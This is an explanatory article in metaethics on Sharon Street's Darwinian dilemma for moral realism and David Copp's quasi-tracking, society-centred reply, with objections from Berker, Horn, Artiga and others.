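# David Copp's quasi-tracking reply to Sharon Street's Darwinian dilemma for moral realism

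## What is the Darwinian dilemma, and which realists does it target?

The Darwinian dilemma is an argument against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Sharon Street presented it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has heavily shaped what humans value, and that realists must explain how this process relates to the moral truths they believe in. If they deny any relation, our moral beliefs could be true only by extraordinary luck. If they assert one, they must claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, which Street thinks is poor science. David Copp, who holds that moral truths depend on what societies need, replied in 2008 that evolved beliefs can track these truths closely enough for reflection to correct the errors.

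The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. Street's target extends beyond morality to every kind of evaluative claim, including claims about what is good for a person or what someone has reason to do.

### Realism, naturalist and non-naturalist

Evaluative attitudes, as Street uses the term, include desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgements about what one ought to do, and unreflective feelings that a situation calls for some response. Realists believe that at least some evaluative truths are stance-independent, meaning that they hold whatever those attitudes are. Such truths can still depend on the attitudes of the person being judged. For example, Hitler would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and universal human rights. But realists hold that, given the attitudes he did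 have, he was depraved whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes towards that judgement.

This definition is stricter than some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true, though some accounts also require independence from human thought. By Street's definition, a person can believe in moral truths and moral mistakes and still be an antirealist. For example, a constructivist might think that you have a reason to do something if the judgement that you have that reason would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state in which your judgements cohere after thorough examination. On this view, you can be wrong about your reasons today, but the view is antirealist because the standard that makes you wrong comes from your own attitudes.

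Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Moral naturalists think they are natural facts, or that natural facts constitute them, much as water is H2O. Philosophers dispute what makes a fact natural, but the usual answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), is that natural facts are the kind that scientific methods tell us about. Naturalists also generally expect moral facts to play a part in causal explanations. Nicholas Sturgeon, for example, argues that Hitler's evil explains both what Hitler did and why we condemn it. Non-naturalists think moral facts are not reducible to natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* treats G. E. Moore as the paradigm case and lists Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Derek Parfit among the more recent defenders. As Street describes the position, irreducible moral facts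 play no part in causal explanations.

### The evolutionary premise

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of human evaluative judgements. Her argument is explicitly conditional: if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she describes, realism faces a serious problem.

As part of her evidence, Street compares judgements that people make with judgements they could have made. Across cultures, people tend to accept that if something would promote one's survival, that is a reason in favour of it, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat well those who have treated us well. The opposite judgements are that promoting one's survival counts against an action, that we owe more to strangers than to our children, and that being treated well by someone is a reason to harm them. These are logically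 possible, but creatures who lived by them would leave few descendants. Kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits relatives who carry the same genes, helps to explain the partiality towards children. Reciprocal altruism, in which helping others is advantageous because they tend to help in return, helps to explain the returning of favours. Chimpanzees similarly support individuals who have groomed them or shared food with them.

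Street describes the influence of natural selection on our evaluative judgements as indirect. Selection worked on basic evaluative tendencies rather than on full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies are wordless, unreflective pulls towards a response, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, and many are far older than language. When our ancestors acquired the capacity for full judgement, which involves language and the ability to question oneself, it built on these tendencies and took much of its content from them. Culture also shapes judgements, but cultural explanations do not always compete with evolutionary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that evolved traits may have contributed to cultural norms such as "family first".

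Street needs only the counterfactual claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that circumstances demanded killing offspring that were not theirs, and the mothers, feeling no strong resentment, would soon be receptive to the killers. If we had evolved more like bonobos, sex with all kinds of partners would seem called for in all kinds of circumstances. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly for the community and regard an individual's survival as good only so far as it was useful to the community. We don't know how closely the ethics of a reflective, lion-like species would follow its instincts after centuries of argument, but the premise requires only a loose correspondence, and it is hard to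 believe that there would be none.

### If there is no relation

Suppose a realist accepts the premise and says that selection has nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. You might arrive, but only by chance, because the wind and tides have no connection with where you want to go. There are vastly many possible evaluative judgements, and selection has pushed us towards those that aided reproduction. If selection is unrelated to which judgements are true, it would be an astonishing coincidence, and a convenient one for the realist, if many of ours were true. On this view, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.

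Realists might reply that reflection can correct for the influence of selection, since people have spent thousands of years criticising their inherited values. Street agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal, but argues that reflection is itself contaminated, because we have to hold some evaluative judgements fixed to assess others. Someone who questions partiality towards their own children by appealing to the equal worth of all children is relying on a second evaluative judgement, which also needs to be justified. We can check our values only against each other and against the non-evaluative facts. If selection pushed all the values we started with in directions unrelated to the truth, the judgements we use as tests are no better than the ones we are testing.

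Given what the realist has conceded, that answer is hard to fault. But it assumes that the moral beliefs we start with are mostly off track. Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, and Street does not conclude that science is hopeless, because we need not regard their initial beliefs as mostly wrong. Our ancestors had to be roughly right about fires, predators and cliffs. Copp tries to show that some evolved moral beliefs were roughly right too, which would give reflection sound beliefs to build on.

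A realist could also accept the sceptical result and remain a realist. As Selim Berker points out in a seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), the argument strictly supports only the claim that either realism is false or our evaluative judgements are unreliable. Street regards wholesale unreliability as too far-fetched to accept, and most realists would presumably agree, since they hope that there are moral facts and that we can know them.

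### If there is a relation

Street thinks the realist does better to say that selection and moral truth are connected. The natural way to connect them is the tracking account, the hypothesis that some evaluative judgements were selected because they were true. Parfit suggested a similar idea to Street in correspondence. He said that human beings may have been selected for the ability to respond to reasons, just as cheetahs were selected for speed and giraffes for long necks.

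This is a claim about evolutionary history, so it has to compete with other explanations of the same facts. Street's alternative is the adaptive link account, according to which these judgements were selected because they prompted adaptive behaviour, whether or not they were true. They linked circumstances to responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface or a Venus flytrap closes when an insect lands. For example, the judgement that a favour is a reason to return it links receiving a favour to returning it, by making a creature feel that the first calls for the second. On both accounts, such judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, but the accounts differ on whether the truth of the judgements was part of the reason.

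Street argues that the adaptive link account is better on every count. It is more parsimonious, because it doesn't mention independent evaluative truths, and it is also clearer. True beliefs are not always useful. Most organisms, for example, would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would use up resources in developing the ability. Knowing about a predator helped because the predator might eat you. An irreducible moral truth poses no such physical danger, so the non-naturalist must explain how perceiving it helped anyone. The naturalist has more to work with, but must still say which natural fact is the fact that one should care for one's offspring, and why perceiving it was an advantage. It seems simpler to say that ancestors who made this judgement cared for their offspring, and so left more of them.

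Lastly, the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. Human concerns about oneself, one's family, strangers and other forms of life seem like a jumble, but on the adaptive link account each would have tended to promote reproduction in ancestral conditions. The account also explains why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and why some tendencies that many people now reject, such as bias against out-groups, are widespread. A defender of tracking can call the judgement about purple false and the bias mistaken, but that does not explain why one is absent and the other widespread.

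The adaptive link account has gaps. Berker points out that it works only if judging that one has a reason to act motivates people enough to change their behaviour, and that many evaluative judgements, such as that an act is permitted but not required, have no obvious motivational effect. It is also unclear why evolution did not supply the motives without the judgements, though Street suggests in a note that judgements are more flexible than reflexes. These objections complicate the explanation but do not give moral truth a role in it, and Berker allows that adaptive links may be part of a fuller explanation. The parsimony point seems weaker against naturalists than against non-naturalists. If moral facts are natural facts that we already believe in, they add nothing to what we think exists.

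Street argues that a realist who asserts a relation between selection and the independent moral truths must accept tracking. Selection pushed us towards those truths, away from them, or in directions unrelated to them. The first possibility is tracking, and the other two return the realist to the Bermuda problem. Street also rejects the suggestion that moral insight is a by-product of some other evolved ability, as astrophysics is. If that other ability bears no relation to moral truth, then a highly specialised capacity arose by fluke. If it already involved some grasp of moral truth, the realist again has to explain where that grasp came from.

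Berker argues that Street equivocates on "tracking". In the broad sense, it means only that evolution tended to bring our judgements into line with the truth. In the narrow sense, it means that evolution did this because true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street's argument commits the realist to the broad claim, but the adaptive link account is an alternative to the narrow one. Something connected to both selection and moral truth, such as the value of survival, might have produced the match without truth giving our ancestors any advantage. Philosophers call such replies third-factor responses. Copp also denies that a realist needs full tracking.

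### The case against naturalists

A naturalist may think the dilemma does not apply to them, because if moral facts are ordinary natural facts, selection could have equipped us to notice them as it equipped us to notice cliffs. Many philosophers who use evolutionary arguments accept this and direct their arguments only at non-naturalists, according to the naturalism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Street also targets naturalists, but first distinguishes those who are realists in the relevant sense from those who are not.

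The test concerns natural-normative identities, which are claims that a given evaluative fact is a particular natural fact. Peter Railton, for example, identifies a person's non-moral good with what that person would want to want if fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want to want a long life, then longevity is part of Ann's good. If her attitudes changed enough, longevity would no longer be part of it. Street therefore classes this view as antirealist and exempts it from the dilemma. One might object that the general formula, good as what one would want to want, stays the same whatever Ann feels. Street replies in a note that evaluative facts can hardly be independent of attitudes on a view that identifies them with facts about attitudes.

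Not everyone will draw the line there. In the first part of *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker asks whether preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that we ought to satisfy people's preferences, should be compatible with realism. One could hold that we ought to satisfy people's preferences regardless of whether anyone thinks we should.

A naturalist might try to show that moral truths are independent of our attitudes by fixing the reference of moral words, a move philosophers call rigidifying. Suppose our actual attitudes settle that "good" refers to some natural property N. Then we can truly say that the good would still have been N even if we had valued quite different things. A second community whose attitudes track a different property, M, can make the same move, and "good" then refers to M when its members use it. When we say that the good is N and they say that it is M, both claims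 are true, because we mean different things by "good." No standard outside everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of the word is better. Street counts this as antirealism too, because the other community has not missed anything.

The example resembles Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. They imagine a planet where different properties regulate the use of moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think we would see its inhabitants as disagreeing with us rather than talking about something else. A naturalist who is a genuine realist in Street's sense has to agree. On this view, the two communities mean the same thing by "good" but disagree about which natural property it is, and some fact independent of both communities' attitudes settles which of them, if either, is right.

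Street runs the dilemma again against these remaining naturalists, applying it to the identities between moral and natural properties instead of to the moral facts. Sturgeon and David Brink, two leading naturalists, hold that we discover which natural property goodness is by combining our best moral theory with our best account of the rest of the world. In practice, we start from judgements we already hold. We are confident that Hitler was depraved, so we look for an account of depravity that fits a psychology like his, and we use further moral judgements to decide which features of that psychology matter. But selection has influenced all of these judgements. If that influence has no relation to the true identities, then for all we know our judgements track natural property M when they ought to track N. If it has a relation, the naturalist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could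 tell which natural facts the evaluative facts are. Street finds this even less credible than the original tracking account, because it is unclear how knowing anything so esoteric could have helped anyone survive or reproduce.

This second round leaves open whether our ancestors could detect the natural facts themselves. If goodness is N, and N affects how well people survive, selection may have made people quite good at noticing N. But the realist must also explain how we could know that goodness is N. Animals were finding water long before anyone knew that it was H2O, and nobody thinks evolution had to track the chemistry. Chemists, however, established that identity from observations we have no reason to think are mostly wrong, whereas on Street's view moral theorists have only their evolved values to start from.

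## How could evolved moral beliefs quasi-track moral truths?

Street argues that a realist who connects natural selection with moral truth has to accept the tracking account. Copp thinks a weaker connection is enough. On his view, selection need not have favoured anyone for grasping moral truths, so long as our moral beliefs ended up close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the errors. The details of Copp's 2008 article given here come mainly from long passages that Barbosa (2019) translates into Portuguese in *Entre Cila e Caríbdis*.

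### Close enough for reflection

On the tracking account, some judgements spread because they were true, whereas quasi-tracking concerns only the result. By Copp's definition, our beliefs quasi-track moral truth if evolution's indirect effect on them, combined with every other influence, leaves them tracking the truth to an epistemically sufficient degree. Horn's *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* quotes the test of sufficiency, which is that our beliefs must "do well enough in tracking the moral truth" that rational reflection could in principle correct sufficiently for any distortion. In Street's Bermuda comparison, the wind and tides would only have to bring the boat within sight of land, not carry it into harbour.

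Since culture and argument also shape moral beliefs, selection may have pushed some beliefs away from the truth. The definition of quasi-tracking also leaves open why selection favoured the beliefs it did. A realist can therefore accept Street's adaptive link account, on which moral judgements spread because they prompted useful behaviour, and still hold that many of those judgements are true.

Horn calls this indirect tracking and illustrates it with hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is good in itself and pain is bad. Pain usually signals bodily harm, so creatures that regarded pain as bad would have tended to survive longer. If pain really is bad, selection gave them a true belief, although not because it was true. The utilitarian can also admit that evolution caused some errors, such as the common belief that we owe very little to distant strangers. Horn considers indirect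 tracking the realist's best option, but rejects it.

The definition doesn't specify how accurate our beliefs must be, and the pattern of the errors probably matters more than their number. An isolated mistake will tend to conflict with other beliefs, so we have a chance to find it by reflecting, but a bias that runs through most of the beliefs we would use as tests may never produce a conflict. This was Street's worry about reflection, so Copp needs a reason to think that we started with fairly good beliefs.

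### From dispositions to shared norms

Copp's evolutionary story has four stages. In the first, natural selection gave our ancestors dispositions to form evaluative attitudes that tended to produce adaptive behaviour. In the second, these dispositions influenced the concepts our ancestors developed and the judgements they were inclined to make. In the third, humans as a result tend to form certain basic moral beliefs without reflection. These three stages are largely Street's own account.

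Copp takes the fourth stage from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Our ancestors evolved a capacity for normative governance, the ability to guide one's behaviour by norms, which includes understanding social norms and feeling shame and guilt. Kitcher suggests that the evolutionary function of this capacity was to hold groups together by countering selfish and antisocial desires. It would have allowed our ancestors to develop a "protomorality" that reinforced their cooperative dispositions, and to pass it down the generations. Through cultural evolution, norms that promoted social stability, peace and cooperation then tended to become more widely accepted, and people came to form moral beliefs in favour of the behaviour these norms required.

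This last stage gives Copp a process that can favour norms for their effects on a whole society. But someone could accept all four stages and still think every moral belief is false, so Copp also needs to say what would make such beliefs true.

### What makes it true that torture is wrong

Copp's answer is the society-centred theory, according to which moral truths depend on which moral standards would serve a society's needs. He explains the theory in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* by distinguishing propositions from standards. "Torture is wrong" expresses a proposition, which people can believe and which is true or false. The corresponding standard is a rule, expressed by the imperative "Do not torture anyone!" People can't believe an imperative, which is neither true nor false, but they can subscribe to the standard. Subscribing involves,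 among other things, being inhibited from torturing and feeling guilty if they take part in it.

On Copp's view, the proposition that torture is wrong is true if and only if the standard prohibiting torture has a certain status, which he calls truth-grounding. The same pattern applies to other kinds of norm. It is impolite to wear a hat indoors if and only if the rule against it has the status that matters for etiquette, which might just be acceptance by the local culture. The pattern covers only basic claims. The truth of "Smith was wrong to steal Jones's car", for example, also depends on whether Smith stole the car.

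Acceptance alone does not give a moral standard the required status. In his 1995 book *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, Copp proposed that a standard has this status if it belongs to the code that the society would be rational to choose. This made moral truth depend on a standard of rational choice, which would itself need justification, raising the worry of a regress. Copp later preferred a version that does not mention choice. On this version, moral standards have the status if having them as its moral code would enable the society to meet its needs, and to further any non-moral values it has, better than alternative rules would.

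In *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, Copp (2012) describes the same idea as a solution to "the problem of sociality". Human beings need to live in societies, but familiar causes of conflict threaten to undermine those societies or make them less successful. The "ideal code" is the one that would do most to reduce this problem if people subscribed to it. In Copp's view, we have a moral duty to do something exactly when, and because, this code requires it.

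Copp's examples of what a society needs include physical integrity, social harmony and peaceful relations with neighbours, according to Gampel's review of Copp's 2007 book, *Morality in a Natural World*. Copp holds that all societies have the same needs, and that a society can meet its own needs only if it enables its members to meet theirs. He discounts the society's existing moral values, so a code cannot qualify just because people already approve of it.

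To find out whether torture is wrong, then, we would have to compare possible codes. Suppose one code prohibits torture and another differs only in letting officials use it. Under the second code, people would be less safe from injury and have more reason to fear those in power. Copp thinks it plausible that people and their societies thrive less well where torture is common. If the prohibition would serve a society's needs better, torture is wrong there even if everyone in that society approves of it. Copp makes the same point about birth control. If the code that would best serve a society permits birth control, members who firmly subscribe to a code that forbids it are mistaken.

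On Copp's theory, an act is wrong relative to a society, much as an object has a weight relative to a gravitational field. Different rules may best serve societies in different circumstances, so Copp treats it as an empirical question whether any rule belongs to the justified code of every society.

### Why the norms would match the needs

Copp argues that cultural evolution favoured norms that promoted stability, peace and cooperation. A society needs much the same things, so the norms that spread should resemble those of the ideal code, and the corresponding moral beliefs should be roughly true. He expects cultural evolution to bring these beliefs closer to the truth over time, and thinks proper deliberation can bring them closer still.

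People don't have to know the society-centred theory for this to work. As Gampel explains, Copp thinks people can be justified in their moral beliefs if they acquire them in a way that reliably leads to mostly true ones. Accepting what their society teaches could be such a way, because societies whose members hold true moral beliefs cope better with their problems, other things being equal.

On this account, truth seems to have some influence on moral beliefs. If a norm spread because it helped societies meet their needs, it spread for something close to the reason that makes the corresponding belief true. But the match is loose, because a norm can spread by working better than the rivals it meets, while the ideal code has to work better than every alternative, including those nobody has tried.

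The theory also gives Copp the naturalist's answer to Street's point about parsimony, because the evolutionary story already uses facts about what societies need. Even if the story didn't include moral truths, that wouldn't show that there are none. The best Darwinian explanations of our capacity to form beliefs about the Big Bang or string theory don't include truths about either, but that is no reason to conclude that there are no such truths.

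This comparison works well against anyone who argues directly from evolution to the absence of moral facts, but less well against Street, who asks how our beliefs could have come to match those facts. Cosmologists can answer that question about the Big Bang by pointing to their observations. Copp thinks we also have independent reasons to believe in moral truths, but part of the dispute is whether those reasons are free of evolutionary influence.

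Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that parsimony poses no new problem for realists. Someone who objects to angels because a world without them is simpler adds nothing to the objection by saying that a world in which our beliefs track angels is less simple than one in which they do not. Similarly, Street's dilemma begins by supposing that there are moral truths, and the hypothesis that we track them does not require any further entities.

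### Returning help and mistreating outsiders

Copp's argument is strongest where the same norm helped individuals to reproduce, helped groups to flourish and meets the needs of societies. The norm of returning help seems to do all three. People who returned favours received more help, groups of such people could cooperate, and social harmony depends on people being able to rely on each other. The evolved belief may still need correcting, since an ideal code would presumably forbid an official to repay a friend's kindness with a public contract. But people can see the damage that corruption does and qualify the norm accordingly, which is the kind of correction that quasi-tracking requires.

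The tendency to treat outsiders worse is a harder case for Copp. It may have helped individuals, whose relatives and partners mostly belonged to their own group, and also groups, which can grow by taking their neighbours' land. Gampel asks why a society could not thrive by teaching its members that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, and suspects that most societies have thrived in this way. If so, Copp must either accept as true a belief that most of us find abhorrent or concede that thriving is a poor sign that a society's moral beliefs are true.

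Copp can often call the belief an error. A code that permits raiding the neighbours invites retaliation, and so works against a society's need for peace. Groups that won their wars may have spread, even though most societies would have done better to avoid war. In such cases the theory can explain both why the bias evolved and why it is mistaken. The relevant society may also be larger than the tribe or nation. On Gampel's reading, Copp would settle a moral disagreement between two communities by looking to the needs of the society that includes both. If people who trade with and depend on each other form a single society, fewer people count as outsiders.

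But the verdict still depends on circumstances. A powerful society with weak neighbours might secure peace on its own terms and meet all its needs while exploiting those neighbours. The needs Gampel lists do not clearly rule this out. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997), Copp argues that his theory, though relativist, allows some acts to be simply wrong and allows members of other societies to have moral status in their own right. In *Morality and Society*, he replies to Anton Leist's charge that the theory has "nasty" implications by arguing that moral truths are most likely "morally necessary", though metaphysically contingent. Still, allowing outsiders to have moral status does not guarantee it. If the code that best served a society gave them none, the theory would seem to imply that they had none relative to that society.

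Horn's utilitarian thinks that evolution misled us into a milder partiality, the belief that we have only weak obligations to distant strangers. On the society-centred theory, that belief may well be true, since a society might meet its needs while doing little for people far away. How badly evolution misled us therefore depends on which moral theory is correct, which is one reason critics accuse Copp of begging the question.

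### Did truth help anyone?

Artiga argues that tracking and adaptive links are complementary explanations, so realists can defend the full tracking account, which is a much stronger claim than quasi-tracking. When a cricket's sensory hairs detect moving air, which is often a sign of a predator, a neuron fires and the cricket flees. Fleeing saves the cricket, but the mechanism would be little use if the neuron did not fire often enough when a predator was there. To explain how the mechanism evolved, we have to mention both the accuracy of the signal and the usefulness of the response. Perhaps moral beliefs likewise spread both because they were true and because they led to adaptive behaviour.

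Artiga also describes a model by the philosopher Fred Dretske that is closer to Copp's proposal. In this model, a neural state happens to correlate with some condition and, by chance, triggers a response that is useful in that condition. Selection preserves this arrangement, and the state comes to represent the condition only afterwards. The state ends up tracking the condition, but its truth cannot explain why selection favoured it, because it did not represent anything at first.

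Artiga argues that evidence for adaptive links is not evidence against tracking, and this seems right. Artiga does not claim to have shown that moral beliefs track moral truths, which would require showing that there are such truths. But the comparison with crickets raises a difficulty, because a cricket that fails to notice a predator is likely to die. If Copp is right about what makes torture wrong, people who fail to notice that it is wrong may suffer no harm themselves, and may even benefit. Much of the harm is to their society, and it may come slowly. This makes it easier to believe that cultural evolution tracked such facts than that genetic selection among individuals did.

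Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, suggest how individuals could have benefited too. They think moral truths are maxims in near-optimal sets of norms, meaning sets that would help generate large, stable and appropriately shared gains from cooperation. People's access to those gains often depended on whether others chose them as partners, and the most reliable way to gain a good reputation was often to deserve it. People also did better if they could recognise partners committed to fair dealing. In these situations, individuals benefited from judging the moral facts correctly.

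Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people could come to accept true norms with some reliability. First, social emotions help, because people notice that their generosity pleases others and enjoy that response. Second, people in mixed societies can see how life goes for neighbours with different norms, who may enjoy mutual support or be trapped in feuds. Third, communities whose norms sustain cooperation tend to do better than others. They conclude that people sometimes accept a norm, such as "do not be cruel", because it is true. They conjecture that we would have responded differently to cruelty if stable cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment.

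This is close to Copp's position, but Sterelny and Fraser claim to vindicate moral thinking only in part. Norms also coordinate behaviour and mark who belongs to a group, and they can do both without being true. Elites promote norms that suit them. Once a norm is established, people have reason to follow it even if it damages cooperation. Where custom forbids men and women to mix, for example, someone who ignores the custom seems strange and unpredictable. Outsiders are a problem for this account too, because the facts it relies on are mostly about cooperation within a group.

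Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy, which helped people navigate and keep calendars even though almost all of its general claims were false. Astronomers eventually corrected those claims, and Copp can hope that moral reflection will likewise correct evolved moral beliefs. But ancient astronomers were under no special pressure to share their neighbours' mistakes, except where astronomy was tied to religion and magic. Moral communities expect their members to hold the accepted beliefs as well as behave well, so a person who begins to doubt a mistaken norm has a reason to stop doubting it.

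## Does the reply beg the question or give up realism?

Street published a *Reply to Copp* alongside his article in 2008. In Barbosa's summary, either Copp's theory doesn't escape the dilemma, or it escapes only because Copp no longer claims that morality is objectively binding.

Which of these is right depends on what the theory implies about reasons. Suppose an official knows that a ban on torture would serve her society best, but she would gain from having a prisoner tortured and doesn't care what her society needs. The ban forbids torture, but the rules of chess also forbid things, and people have to follow those only if they want to play. Does the official have a reason simpliciter to obey the ban, meaning a reason that actually counts for her and not just one according to some set of rules? Berker (2014) notes in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*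 that Street sometimes defines realism partly in terms of attitude-independent truths about such reasons.

If Copp says that the official has a reason not to torture, regardless of anyone's attitudes, he is making a claim about how people should live, and Street will ask how evolved creatures could know it. If he says only that the best code forbids torture, social research could in principle confirm it, but the official can agree and still torture. Street concludes that Copp's view is not realist in the sense her dilemma targets.

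### Assuming the answer

Copp's explanation of why evolved beliefs are roughly true works only if moral truths depend on what societies need. In a passage that Berker quotes, Street objects that a realist can't just assume a body of views about how to live and then point out that evolution pushed us towards them, because this "merely trivially reasserts the coincidence". Someone who thought that morality consisted in leaving as many descendants as possible could argue in the same way, and more easily than Copp, that natural selection had made us good judges of morality.

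Street accepts some circular reasoning, because without it we could not defend perception either. She compares two defences of our ability to detect medium-sized objects. In the first, someone looks around, sees six chairs, a laptop and a table, notes that evolution produced the capacity behind this judgement, and concludes that the capacity is reliable. In the second, someone reasons that such objects can injure, feed or eat a creature, so creatures that detected them accurately tended to leave more offspring. Both defences rely on what people have learned by perception, but only the second explains why accuracy would have helped. Street thinks this explanation gives us good reason to trust perception, while the first defence gives us none. She thinks replies such as Copp's resemble the first defence.

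David Enoch, a non-naturalist, faces the same charge. His third-factor response starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value survival and what promotes it, so it led them towards some true beliefs, although those beliefs did not spread because they were true. Berker explains the structure with an everyday example. If you tell me you intend to stay at home tomorrow, and you do, my belief that you would was not a lucky guess. Your intention caused both my belief and your staying, and neither of these caused the other. In a third-factor response, a natural fact helps to cause the moral belief and also helps to make it true, but the second link is not causal. For Enoch, the fact that an act promotes survival is part of what makes the act good.

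Berker counts Copp's reply, like Enoch's, as a third-factor response, with the needs of societies in place of survival. Enoch assumes only that survival is at least somewhat good, which almost everyone accepts. Horn points out that this could be true even if natural beauty mattered far more and we all had a duty to sacrifice ourselves for it, or if excruciating suffering were better than survival. Enoch's premise does not rule out such moralities, so it cannot explain why our own moral beliefs would be close to the truth. Copp's theory does rule them out, at least for any society that could not meet its needs by living that way, but it assumes much more, since Copp must defend a complete account of moral truth.

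### The cult leader and the demon

Horn argues that no such premise is available to a realist who takes evolution seriously. The realist has to choose between indirect tracking and what Horn calls the distortion hypothesis, which says that the moral beliefs selection favoured are not positively correlated with the moral truths. Nobody could prove the distortion hypothesis, because we would have to compare the favoured beliefs with a list of moral truths, and anyone who had such a list would have no reason to be a sceptic. But the hypothesis can undermine our justification without being proved, because we are not justified in holding our moral beliefs if there is a fairly high chance that most of them are false.

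So the realist needs a reason to prefer indirect tracking. Horn thinks that any such reason will include a moral claim, because we cannot tell from the natural facts alone which of them make acts right or wrong. And selection has influenced the judgements we would use to support that claim. Horn compares us to someone whom a cult leader has brainwashed into supernatural beliefs. The leader got these beliefs from visions while taking a new drug, and the follower wants to know whether the drug reveals the truth. Comparing the visions with the follower's own supernatural beliefs would be useless, because the two would agree even if the drug produced only nonsense. Horn notes that Copp makes a similar point in his 2008 article.

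A realist can reply that trusting perception involves the same circularity, since biologists had to rely on their senses to learn how the senses evolved. If we may trust our senses before we have an evolutionary account of them, perhaps we may also trust our moral judgements and use them to rule out distortion by evolution.

Horn agrees that moral judgements deserve some trust at the start, but argues that we can lose this entitlement. Suppose God tells you that a demon, rather than physical objects, causes all your perceptions, and you know nothing about the demon's intentions. It might show you a tree only when there is a tree, or you might be an eight-armed slimy creature in a world nothing like the one you seem to see. You could not show that the demon hasn't misled you badly by pointing out that the objects in your experience and real objects both roughly obey Newton's laws, because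 your only evidence about real objects comes from the demon. Horn thinks you would no longer be justified in any of your beliefs about the physical world. The same would be true if the demon were only one strong influence on your perceptions, provided you could not tell which ones it had affected.

According to Horn, truth plays no role in the best explanation of how evolution influenced our moral beliefs, and we have no reason to think that the influence was benign. The biology of perception does not leave us in this position, because creatures that misperceived predators were more likely to be eaten.

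The analogy fits non-naturalism better than it fits Copp's view. Horn's demon is wholly distinct from the objects we seem to see, whereas Copp thinks norms spread partly for reasons close to those that make them correct. Horn also claims that believing we should care for our children would have been just as adaptive even if we had been obliged to kill them. If Copp is right, the obligation could not have been different while everything else stayed the same. People would be obliged to kill their children only in a society that needed them to do so, and in that society a norm of caring for children would have had quite different effects.

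Horn could answer that the real worry is that Copp's theory is false. If the social facts were the same but morality had nothing to do with what societies need, we would still have evolved the same beliefs, and they might be badly wrong. So Copp's account of how norms spread helps only someone who already has a reason to accept his account of what makes norms correct.

*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes two claims that realists make in reply to Street. Naturalists claim that there was selection for dispositions that reliably led to the truth. Minimalists claim only that there was selection of dispositions that were in fact reliable, and the article argues that this weaker claim is unacceptable in principle. Copp's definition of quasi-tracking requires no more than the minimalist claim, but his story about norms and social needs comes close to the naturalist claim. So he may do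 better to rely on the story than on the definition.

### Begging the question against whom?

Copp returned to the charge of question-begging in 2019. He argued that whether an argument begs the question depends on the context in which someone offers it, and that neither third-factor responses nor his own quasi-tracking response does so in every context. If someone accepts the society-centred theory but worries, after reading Street, that evolution makes moral truths unknowable, Copp can answer them from premises they already accept. His reply also seems fair if the complaint is that realists cannot reconcile their view with evolutionary biology, because assessing that complaint requires asking what realists could explain if their view were true.

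Copp's reply cannot, however, persuade someone who already finds the debunking argument convincing, because that person has stopped relying on the moral beliefs that would support his theory. That alone is a weak criticism, since no argument persuades people who reject its premises. But if Horn is right, everyone who learns how our moral beliefs arose should stop relying on them, including Copp. Copp can use moral premises only if we can still trust them after learning the evolutionary facts, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

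Berker thinks that Street faces this problem too. Her own view, Humean constructivism, implies that you have conclusive reason to do something if you judge that you do and doing it doesn't conflict with your deeper judgements about your reasons. This explains why you are mostly right about your own reasons, whatever evolution did to you, because your judgements determine what those reasons are. But it doesn't explain why you would be right about other people's reasons, which depend on their judgements. Street could say that people work out what others have reason to do by applying the constructivist theory to facts about those people's attitudes, but a realist can say the same about a realist theory. If someone knows that Copp's theory is true, they can investigate what a society needs and infer what is wrong there.

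Street needs some reason to think that constructivism can be known and realist theories cannot. She argues that an alien with values quite unlike ours could reach antirealism from the same considerations, so the view does not depend on any particular set of values. Berker disagrees, because Street's view implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun, has conclusive reason to do it. An alien whose most certain evaluative judgement was that Caligula has no such reason would reject her view. Street has written an article to make this implication seem less shocking, which suggests that evaluative judgements affect whether people accept her view.

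Berker's alien example also makes Darwin less important to the dilemma. The alien might not have evolved at all, or might have come into existence five minutes ago, and could still wonder why its value judgements should be true. Berker thinks the problem is how to show that any basic faculty is reliable without using it, and that evolutionary theory merely makes this problem vivid. Katia Vavova argues similarly that if debunkers demand a defence of moral belief that assumes no moral claims, the same demand would undermine perception. She adds that if they instead claim evolution has probably led us astray, they need some idea of where the moral truth lies.

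This would settle the matter if perception were as hard to defend as moral judgement. Street and Horn deny that it is, arguing that evolutionary theory gives us a reason to expect accurate perception. Berker replies by imagining a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. It includes a story about people carefully checking books of this kind and destroying the inaccurate ones. The story gives us no reason to trust the book, and Berker thinks the evolutionary defence gives us no more reason to trust perception.

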